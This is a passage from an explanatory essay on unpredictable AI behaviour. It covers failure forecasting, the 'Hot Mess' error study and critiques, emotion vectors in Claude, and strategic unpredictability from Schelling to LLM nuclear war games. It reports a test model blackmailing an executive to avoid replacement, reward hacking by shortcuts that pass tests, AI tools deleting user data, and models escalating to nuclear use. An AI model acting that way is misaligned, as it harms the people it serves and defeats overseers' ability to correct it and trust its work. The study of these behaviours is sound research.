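These methods estimate the risk of queries that the testers already have. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to forecast the risk from queries that nobody has sent yet. For each query in a test set, they estimate the "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If people send n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

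1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every conversation carries the same risk. In practice, a few queries often carry most of the risk, and a larger set of queries is likely to include riskier ones. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern, with −ln p for the riskiest query falling roughly as a power of the number of queries.

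Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability, p, of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase in queries also reduces it by a third, p should be about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. The researchers fit such a curve to the ten riskiest queries in their test set and extend it.

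The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest query, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A company planning a release should prefer the method that underestimates less often, because an underestimate gives it false confidence.

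A factor of ten is still a wide margin, because a forecast of ten harmful answers a day could mean anything from one to a hundred. The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Most were for the probability of one specific harmful text, although a smaller trial that counted any answer with a telltale keyword also gave accurate forecasts. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Attackers who change their wording after seeing what works would break that assumption.

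### Consistent and inconsistent errors

You can't tell from a failure rate whether a model would make the same mistake again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between attempts. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting as a "hot mess" with no stable goal. As an example of seemingly random failure, they cite a news report from July 2025 about an AI coding tool that wiped a software company's database.

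They split the error in a model's answers to a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

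Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. We can write each answer as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. A model that picks each option half the time has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5). Its squared bias is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the squared distance from each answer to the average is also 0.5.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
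|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B 90%, A 10% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Half A, half B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For multiple-choice tests, the study's main results use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions, instead of squared distance. The researchers report similar patterns with both measures.

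The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so the variance on those tests reflects changes in the prompt as well as random sampling.

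Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with little difference in accuracy.

When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, so more thinking does not necessarily make a model erratic. Perhaps an unusually long attempt often means the model has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget lets it find and correct mistakes.

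The effect of model size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest group of questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the total error.

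Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems working on hard tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways, which they compare to industrial accidents.

### Averaging repeated answers

The average of E independent answers to the same question has 1/E the variance of a single answer, because their random deviations partly cancel. Bias stays the same, because averaging doesn't change the model's typical answer.

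Hägele and colleagues checked this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option across groups of up to 32 answers. As the theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and error-incoherence fell with it.

Voting works in a similar way when the model is choosing between options. If a model picks a harmful option 1% of the time and acts only on the majority of three independent draws, it will act on the harmful option about 0.03% of the time. For a failure that occurs once in ten million draws, the chance falls to about three in 10¹⁴. But voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, so if some request makes it choose the harmful option 60% of the time, a vote of three raises that to 65%.

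Hägele and colleagues point out that although you can ask a question 32 times, you usually cannot restore the world to its earlier state and let an agent act 32 times. An agent could propose its next step several times and carry out the most common proposal, using several times as much computation. That would protect against an unusual proposal at that step, but it would not undo the effects of steps the agent had already taken.

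### What critics made of the study

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning. They also needed tasks with a definite right answer, because bias is undefined without one, so they could say little about open-ended goals. They believe the objectives behind their tasks were well specified. For a model trained on a flawed objective, they would expect consistent pursuit of that objective to account for more of the error as the model became more capable.

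*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that error-incoherence measures the share of error due to variance, not the size of the errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent but almost never go wrong. A rock would score as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the study rules out by assumption a model that deliberately deceives people.

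The objection about shares is strong. In the table of two-option answers, the model that picks B 90% of the time and the one that picks A 90% of the time have the same variance, so they are equally consistent, but their error-incoherence is 10% and 90% respectively. A model can therefore score as more "incoherent" just by getting more answers right, which makes the findings on model size hard to interpret. The link with long reasoning is less open to this objection, because accuracy was lower on the questions that took longest, and in the two-option example lower accuracy would reduce the measure.

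One of the study's researchers replied to the post, agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the study had measured, and promised revisions. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where the version quoted in the post used "incoherence".

Other critics accept the measurements but dispute the interpretation. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested, so they cannot establish how those models fail. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines at least three problems with different causes and fixes.

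In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the study's raw data and report that larger models were more consistent, not less, on most conventional measures. To test newer models, they also wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a coherent model should have a settled view, sampled 20 answers to each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions.

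The OpenAI and Anthropic models, which included some of the newest, each kept to one position in all 20 answers for 71% to 94% of the questions. Models that other researchers had trained to misbehave in one narrow way were much less consistent. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was.

Graham and colleagues designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they do not claim that the newest models are coherent in general. Their questions also required no long chains of reasoning or action, so the results cast little doubt on the better-supported half of the earlier study. Twenty consistent answers do not rule out a rare departure either. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model that gives them could still answer differently up to 14% of the time.

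### Moving the risk from draws to inputs

Developers who remove random draws to prevent rare failures only move the risk, because a deterministic model still gives harmful answers to some inputs. With enough users, somebody will eventually type one of those inputs.

Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. A developer who fixed the model's answer to the original wording would have learned little about its answers to the other wordings.

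Random and predictable failures can also have the same average rate. One chatbot might have a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on any input, while another always fails on one input in ten million and never on the rest. With 100 million different inputs a day, each would fail about ten times a day.

The deterministic chatbot's faults are much easier to find and repair, because it fails again whenever somebody repeats the input. If the same 100 million inputs came back the next day, the repaired chatbot would handle all of them, while the random one would fail on about ten that it had handled the day before. An attacker would also gain nothing by sending the deterministic chatbot the same request 10,000 times.

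The benefit of this depends on how many inputs a repair covers. If every day brings new inputs and the repair covers only the exact wording that failed, the deterministic chatbot will go on failing about ten times a day. Anyone who learns of a fault in it can also exploit that fault every time until engineers repair it. A request that always succeeds can spread across the internet in an afternoon, while one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is a nuisance for an attacker to use. Engineers can also repair a random system more easily if they have recorded its seeds.

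Determinism therefore helps most where inputs repeat and engineers can fix the general causes of faults. For actions that nobody can undo, it is safer to remove the system's ability to take them. An agent without permission to delete a firm's records cannot delete them, whatever the random draw or the input.

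## How emotion-like states change what a system does

A system may fail much more often in some internal states than in others, and its overall failure rate can hide this. Researchers have found states in language models that affect behaviour roughly as emotions might affect a person's, and changing these states can change what a model does. The researchers label them with words such as "desperate", but none of this research shows that models feel anything.

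Behaviour caused by an emotion-like state looks erratic to anyone who can't see the state, but people can in principle measure that state.

### A state that observers cannot see

Suppose a new warehouse robot counts its late deliveries over the past hour. At a blocked aisle, it waits if the count is below three and takes a detour otherwise. It makes no random draws. Staff who see only the aisle would find that the robot usually waits but sometimes turns round for no apparent reason. In a quiet month, the count is three or more at one blockage in five. The staff see an average over the two states:

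P(detour) = P(high count) × 1 + P(low count) × 0 = 0.2

A robot that took a detour at random with probability 0.2 would produce the same record. But anyone who can read the first robot's counter can predict exactly when it will take a detour. Without the seed, no one can predict the random robot's detours any better than the 0.2 probability allows.

The two robots also respond differently to a change in conditions. In December, late deliveries pile up, and the count is high at four out of five blockages. The counting robot now takes a detour at 80% of blockages, although nobody has changed its policy, while the random robot still takes one at 20%. A test gives a reliable failure rate for the counting robot only if the hidden state is as common in the test as it will be in use.

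### Finding emotion vectors in Claude

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions.

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and extracted the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

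Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, uses a simple version of the calculation, which subtracts the average activations for neutral text from the average for stories about an emotion. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example:

- average for stories about desperation: (0.9, 0.4, 0.2)
- average for neutral text: (0.1, 0.4, 0.8)
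- "desperate" vector: (0.8, 0, −0.6)

To measure desperation in a new text, researchers multiply the model's activations on that text by the desperation vector, number by number, and add the results. If the vector is (0.8, 0, −0.6), activations of (0.5, 0.7, 0.5) give a score of 0.4 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.1.

Researchers can also change the state by "steering", which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is running:

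new activations = old activations + α × vector

With α = 0.5, the activations become (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) and the desperation score rises from 0.1 to 0.6. A negative α lowers the score. The model's weights stay the same, but its later layers use the altered activations, so the probabilities of its next tokens change.

Anthropic checked that the vectors respond to more than emotional wording. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

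These states are mostly short-lived, and the model recalculates them as it goes along. The vectors encode whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, so they may follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story. Someone with the weights and the full text can measure these states, but an ordinary user cannot.

### Blackmail under pressure

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect harmful behaviour. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It read company emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

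The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. This alone doesn't show that the vector caused the choice, because the same events might have produced both the spike and the choice. Steering tests whether it did by changing the vector while keeping the emails the same. The table combines Anthropic's results with the steered rates that Jeong quotes from the study.

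| Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Blackmail 22% of the time |
| More "desperate" | Blackmail 72% of the time |
| More "calm" | No blackmail |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | The model revealed the affair to the whole company |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |

The result for strong anger is odd because blackmail works only while the secret is kept. Some theorists argue that anger can make threats more believable, but here the model gave up its leverage by revealing the secret immediately. Anyone who had tested only moderate anger would have predicted more blackmail from strong anger and missed this different kind of harm.

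The nervousness result counts against the rule that less negative emotion is always safer. Anthropic suggests that lowering the nervousness vector removed some of the model's hesitation.

A hidden state can also make majority voting increase harmful choices, because voting reduces them only when the system makes them less than half the time. If every scenario carried the average risk, taking the majority choice from three runs would cut the default blackmail rate from 22% to about 12% but raise the rate under "desperate" steering from 72% to about 81%.

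### Cheating without visible signs

In a second set of experiments, the model faced programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It noticed that the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Researchers call this "reward hacking" because the model satisfies a proxy objective, in this case passing the tests, without doing what its designers wanted.

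The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut worked. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

When the researchers reduced "calm", the model's text was full of outbursts in capital letters, which would have given a supervisor plenty of warning. Raising "desperate" increased cheating as much as reducing "calm" did, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical, so a supervisor who judged the model's state by its tone would have missed those cases.

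Anthropic therefore suggests monitoring the vectors, so that a spike in desperation prompts a closer look at the model's output. This one warning sign might catch many kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list. It would also produce false alarms, since in the blackmail test the "desperate" vector was already active while the model was reading the executive's desperate emails, before it had done anything wrong.

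### Does steering show how models normally behave?

The blackmail tests used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails. Steering shows that a pattern can change behaviour when researchers impose it, but ordinary text may never push the pattern as far. Jeong found that strong steering made some small models repeat themselves or produce garbled text, so a large effect may come partly from damage to the model.

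In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models towards six emotions while the models made choices in situations based on economic games, such as how much money to return to somebody who had trusted them with it. The researchers measured how far each choice moved as a share of the possible range, and how far it moved in the direction that research on people would predict.

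Suppose a model returns £6 out of a possible £10 in a neutral state, and research suggests that angry people return less. If steering the model towards anger lowers the amount to £4 in one scenario and raises it to £8 in another, the average movement is 20% of the range, but the average movement in the predicted direction is zero. Similarly, the choices of Gemma-3-4B, one of Google's small open models, moved by about 25% of the range, with almost no net movement in the predicted direction.

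Random vectors changed the models' choices about as much as emotion vectors did, so much of the change may come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector represents. In most models, emotion vectors shifted choices in the predicted direction more than random vectors did, but the effect was usually small. Anthropic's blackmail result is harder to explain as general disturbance, because the "desperate" and "calm" vectors moved the blackmail rate in opposite directions.

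Lin and colleagues also found that 18 of 23 models moved further when they reasoned step by step before choosing. They suggest that an early bias has more chances to compound over a long chain of reasoning. They trained a simple program to spot telltale words in the reasoning and send suspect decisions back to be reconsidered. This reduced the movement by only 4% to 9%, and a filter that relies on words would do little about desperation that doesn't show in the text.

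Other researchers try to induce an emotion through the prompt rather than by changing activations. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), Ho, Zhu and colleagues had models imagine an emotional scene and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game psychologists use to study decisions. A player draws 100 cards, choosing among four decks each time. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because their penalties are larger, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. In an earlier study of people, a happy mood led to faster early gains, apparently because happy players relied more on intuition.

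Induced emotion had no significant average effect on the models' results. In most comparisons, the ordinary randomness of sampling at temperature 1 was larger than any effect of emotion. Anger did change behaviour in particular combinations of model and agent design. It made an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made the same design built on GPT-oss-20b explore more and settle later. Neither change reliably led to worse decisions afterwards.

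*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares the two methods and reports that steering produced more human-like choices than prompting, but that its effects were smaller and less reliable. For many tasks, steering changed little beyond the style of the answer unless the model reasoned first.

These studies mostly used much smaller models than Claude, and their games put the models under less pressure than a threat of replacement does. They are evidence against assuming that an "angry" model will behave like an angry person, but they don't refute Anthropic's findings.

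The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) question whether "emotion" is the right word. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that Anthropic found learned representations of emotional concepts. In people, they say, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity on different occasions, so a consistent pattern for fear in a model looks more like the meaning of a word than a state of fear. *When emotion descriptors fail*, a LessWrong post, objects to the labels because a vector involved in reward hacking may serve a function with no close human equivalent, such as managing conflicting demands on the model's output.

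For safety, the name given to an emotion-like state matters less than the state's effect on blackmail and cheating, but it matters more if developers use the name to predict what a model will do in untested situations, because the analogy to human emotion may mislead them.

### Distress in ordinary conversations

Chatbots were producing emotional outbursts well before anyone published these vectors. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted them or argued about what year it was. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could lead the chatbot to respond in a tone the company had not intended, and limited conversations to five turns.

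Microsoft attributed the chatbot's seemingly random outbursts to what had built up earlier in the conversation. Without measurements of the chatbot's activations, nobody can say whether it had anything like a "desperate" vector or was just continuing a dramatic dialogue.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) cite press reports from 2025 that Google's Gemini had deleted a user's project after what looked like a crisis of self-worth. They studied such behaviour without steering by giving models puzzles and questions and repeatedly rejecting the answers. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10.

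Gemma-3-27B's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 by the eighth turn. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5, compared with fewer than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. A tester who asked each question only once would have seen very little of this.

The experiment mostly measured what models said about themselves, which is weaker evidence of what they would do. It also found a few changes in behaviour. For example, Gemini Flash refused to respond to any more messages that called it wrong.

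### Emotion as an interrupt

In his 1967 article "Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition", Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made a case for building something like emotion into a machine. He considered a system that has many goals but can work on only a few things at a time. If it always finished its current task first, it would respond too late to anything urgent. It needs a mechanism that detects urgent events and can interrupt the task to redirect attention. Simon argued that emotion does this in people.

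A warehouse robot might need an interrupt that makes it stop when its battery overheats, however many parcels are waiting. The stop would look unexplained to a bystander who cannot see the temperature, but the engineers would know what triggers the interrupt and could test it before use.

Simon also recognised that an interrupt triggered by an intense and persistent event may disrupt behaviour instead of helping the system adapt. An impossible programming task is somewhat like this, since every attempt fails and the model has no honest way to make the failures stop.

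Emotion vectors may not be interrupts in Simon's sense. Goldenberg and Gross say that fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, whereas Claude's vectors only influence its output as any other feature of the context would. But Anthropic's experiments mainly measured outputs, so they don't show whether the vectors also change what the model attends to. The model blackmailed people more often without the "nervous" vector, so that vector had at least one effect that a designer might want from an interrupt.

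### Removing the state or hiding it

A developer whose chatbot has outbursts will probably want to train them away. Anthropic warns that this may leave the underlying state in place and teach the model to mask it, which would be a form of learned deception and might spread to other behaviour. Anthropic would prefer models that show such states openly. The study did not test this prediction by training a model to suppress its emotions and then looking for hidden ones. But in the coding tests, the model cheated while its writing stayed composed, which shows that a state can affect behaviour without appearing in the text.

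Soligo and colleagues paired 280 frustrated answers with calm answers to the same puzzles and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. The share of high-frustration answers fell from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training, and scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not drop.

They also checked whether the training had changed only the model's output. Internal measures of negative emotion fell too, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. Training only layers 40 onwards did not work well, but training layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. If the model had merely learned to choose calmer words at the end, training the later layers should have been enough.

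The researchers found no sign that suppression had produced a hidden state in Gemma. They still caution against relying on the method in more capable models, which may be better able to keep a state out of their output. They are especially wary of training emotion out of a model's written reasoning, because that could remove a useful warning while leaving its cause in place.

The repair also often failed once a spiral was under way. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extremely frustrated answer, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. A developer who tested it only from a calm start would have thought the problem was almost gone. Both groups would prefer to prevent such states earlier in training, but they leave that to future work. Anthropic, for instance, proposes including more examples of people staying composed under pressure.

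## Unpredictability used as a threat

An agent that nobody can predict may be harder to bully, because opponents who can't be sure it will back down take a risk every time they push it. Some strategists have therefore argued that a government in a crisis should let its behaviour become less certain, or at least appear to. This differs from bluffing at random in poker. Randomness in such games keeps an opponent from working out your next move, as Schelling's *Randomization of threats and promises* (1959) explains, whereas a threat is useless unless the opponent knows about the danger.

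### A risk in place of a certainty

A government's threat to start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory is hard to believe, because the war would destroy the government too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines someone in a rowing boat who tells his companion to row, or he will tip the boat over and drown them both. The companion won't believe him, but he is more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, because a person who would never choose to drown may still accept a small chance of it.

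Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In its purest form, it is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a fixed probability each time of starting an all-out war. The owner tells the Russians the odds and proves that the box will run until they meet his demands, and that he cannot stop it. Because he has given up the choice, the Russians no longer need to ask whether he would choose war.

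Suppose an opponent gains 10 by holding out if nothing goes wrong, loses 100 in a disaster, and gets 0 by giving way. If p is the probability of disaster, the expected utility of holding out is

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 100 = 10 − 110p

This falls below zero once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An opponent who maximizes expected utility will therefore give way at a risk of 10%.

Keeping the risk small also lowers the threatener's expected loss. Suppose he gains 10 if the opponent gives way, gains nothing if the opponent holds out and no disaster follows, and loses 100 if there is a disaster. The table shows how often opponents must give way for him to break even, and what happens if they hold out in ten crises.

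| Risk of disaster | Opponent's expected utility from holding out | How often opponents must give way | Chance of at least one disaster if they hold out ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 9% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 33% | 40% |
| 10% | −1 | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | −45 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 100% | −100 | 91% | 100% |

At a 10% risk of disaster, the threat is worth making if it works more than half the time, while a threat of certain disaster would have to work more than ten times in eleven. But the risk from misjudging opponents accumulates in the same way as the rare failures of a chatbot. If opponents hold out in ten crises, each with a 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

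An opponent might hold out because they value the prize more than the threatener thinks. An opponent who stood to gain 20 would not give way until the risk passed about 17%. Opponents may also underestimate the risk because earlier crises ended safely. Even if the true risk is 10% per crisis, there is a 59% chance that five in a row will end safely, and an opponent who has come through all five may conclude that the danger was never real.

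### Why the risk must be small, and outside the threatener's control

A threat meant to deter an attack can make disaster nearly certain if the opponent attacks, because nothing happens otherwise. But when the aim is to make an opponent withdraw its army, the danger has to begin before the army leaves. If Schelling's box had a 50% chance of going off each day and the withdrawal took three days, the chance of war before it was complete would be 87.5%, however willing the opponent was to leave. At 1% a day, the chance would be about 3%. Schelling considers a small probability better than a large one for such threats.

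Governments have no such box. Schelling thought they could create a similar risk by sending troops into a disputed area or letting a small war continue, because people in a crisis act on false alarms, misunderstand messages and lose control of subordinates. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope where a person may slip despite trying not to, and where nobody knows exactly how much each step adds to the risk. The side making the threat cannot set this risk at 10%, and the two sides may estimate it very differently.

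Schelling also warns against trying to "keep the enemy guessing" about what you will choose to do, because the enemy may reason that you will prefer not to retaliate when the time comes. Uncertainty is more useful when it concerns events that neither side fully controls. In August 2026, an essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommended his idea as a way for the United States to deter China.

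### Madness and anger

Other theorists focused on uncertainty about the threatener's state of mind. In a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", the strategist Daniel Ellsberg argued that a leader who seems somewhat mad can make threats that nobody would believe from a sane one. Hitler was his main example. With the payoffs above, the threat works if the opponent thinks there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that the leader would carry it out, even if the opponent isn't convinced that the leader is mad.

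The economist Robert Frank made a related argument about ordinary emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose a thief steals a bag worth £200, and taking him to court would cost the owner £300 in lost wages. A calm, calculating owner would let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this can steal from her safely. If she is known to lose her temper over such things, the thief expects her to go to court even though she would lose money by doing so. That expectation may deter him from stealing the bag, in which case she never has to act on her anger.

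Anger protects the owner because it makes her response easier to predict. She is irrational only in the sense that she will give up more to punish the thief than the bag is worth. A person who got angry at only some thefts would deter fewer thieves, and one who also got angry at innocent people would give thieves less reason to behave. Anger also has to be visible and hard to fake, or everybody would pretend to have a temper and thieves would stop believing them.

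The emotion-like states in language models meet these conditions poorly. An opponent who sees only the text may miss them, and strong anger made Claude throw away its threat in the blackmail test. Developers who wanted a system that reliably retaliated could write and publish a rule requiring it to.

### Nixon's secret alert

President Richard Nixon tried to use a reputation for madness to end the Vietnam War. The National Security Archive (2023), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, describes a March 1969 White House memorandum that proposed making the Soviets worry that the Americans "may get out of control". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later explained the strategy as pushing "so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think the Americans might be crazy.

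Nixon's confidence in such threats came partly from President Eisenhower, who believed a nuclear warning to China had helped end the Korean War in 1953. State Department staff who checked the story in 1965 found no documents showing a warning that specific. The Archive thinks any warning probably mattered little to Mao's decision.

In spring 1969, Nixon had the US Navy practise laying mines so that North Vietnam would expect a blockade, but this failed to intimidate Hanoi. In October, he dropped a plan to bomb and mine North Vietnam and ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert instead. Bombers flew with nuclear weapons, and American warships shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to Haiphong. Commanders had instructions to take steps that the Soviets would notice but not find threatening.

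The Archive reports no evidence from Soviet sources that Moscow was aware of the alert, and says the alert changed neither Soviet policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in the peace talks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), nobody told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the alert was for, and State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain its purpose.

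The alert did carry some risk because it coincided with a planned exercise in which American officers would send one another practice messages about using nuclear weapons. Intelligence officials worried that the Soviets might intercept these messages and connect them with the real bombers, so the defence secretary cut back the exercise. Nixon had therefore created some danger of war without giving Moscow a clear reason to make concessions, since an opponent has no reason to back down over a risk it hasn't noticed.

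### Whether a reputation for madness helps

Roseanne McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019) was the first test of the madman theory on a large number of leaders. McManus used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed to others, then compared this with how well they deterred challenges and fared in crises. A reputation for madness made deterrence worse. It sometimes hurt leaders in crisis bargaining too, though it may have helped under certain conditions. McManus later corrected a coding error that had affected all her main regressions, and reported that most of the changes left her conclusions intact.

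Her results point to what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a mad leader cannot credibly promise to leave others alone once they have given in. The earlier example assumed that giving way ended the danger. Suppose instead that an opponent who gives way still faces a 5% chance of disaster, because the leader may attack anyway. Giving way is now worth −5, while holding out at a risk of 10% is worth −1, so the opponent holds out. Only the difference between the two risks puts pressure on the opponent. A leader who seems equally dangerous whatever others do gives them no reason to obey him, and they may look for allies instead.

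Scholars who reviewed the theory in 2020 describe a more basic difficulty in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Leaders struggle to persuade anyone that they are truly mad, because reputations form early in their time in office. A cautious leader who suddenly acts wildly may just seem to be pretending.

The statistical evidence is limited because few leaders have had a reputation for madness. In Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy*, McManus says that press reports accused fewer than 8% of leaders in office from 1986 to 2010 of insanity, even counting casual remarks, and regularly called fewer than 2% of them madmen. It is also hard to separate the effects of the reputation from those of actual madness. An earlier article on the research, LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, points out that seeming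 mad might bring benefits while being mad leads to strategic mistakes. A leader's poor record could therefore come from either the reputation or actual madness.

Still, the evidence gives little support to a general policy of seeming mad. The favourable findings concern particular kinds of crisis, and a leader cannot easily adopt a reputation for madness in one crisis and drop it in the next.

### Language models in simulated crises

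Researchers have begun to put language models in the leaders' role. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that several models, all now old, tended to escalate simplified conflicts.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, but half of those ended in a knockout well before then.

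The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, because it played both sides in the game against itself.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or above | Strategic nuclear threat or above | All-out nuclear war | Wins against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 8 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 4 of 12 |
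| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 6 of 12 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. He also counts every option higher on the scale as "use", including two that only threaten a strategic strike, so the share of games in which a model fired a weapon may be lower. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Gemini came closest to Nixon's strategy. It described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and almost none for GPT-5.2. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, while the other two matched theirs on more than 70% of turns. Gemini was also the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent enemy strike.

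Unpredictability did not obviously help Gemini. Opponents rated its announcements "not credible" 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude's, and it won the fewest games, four out of twelve. But a model with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer out of twelve about 19% of the time, so the record is weak evidence that unpredictability hurt Gemini.

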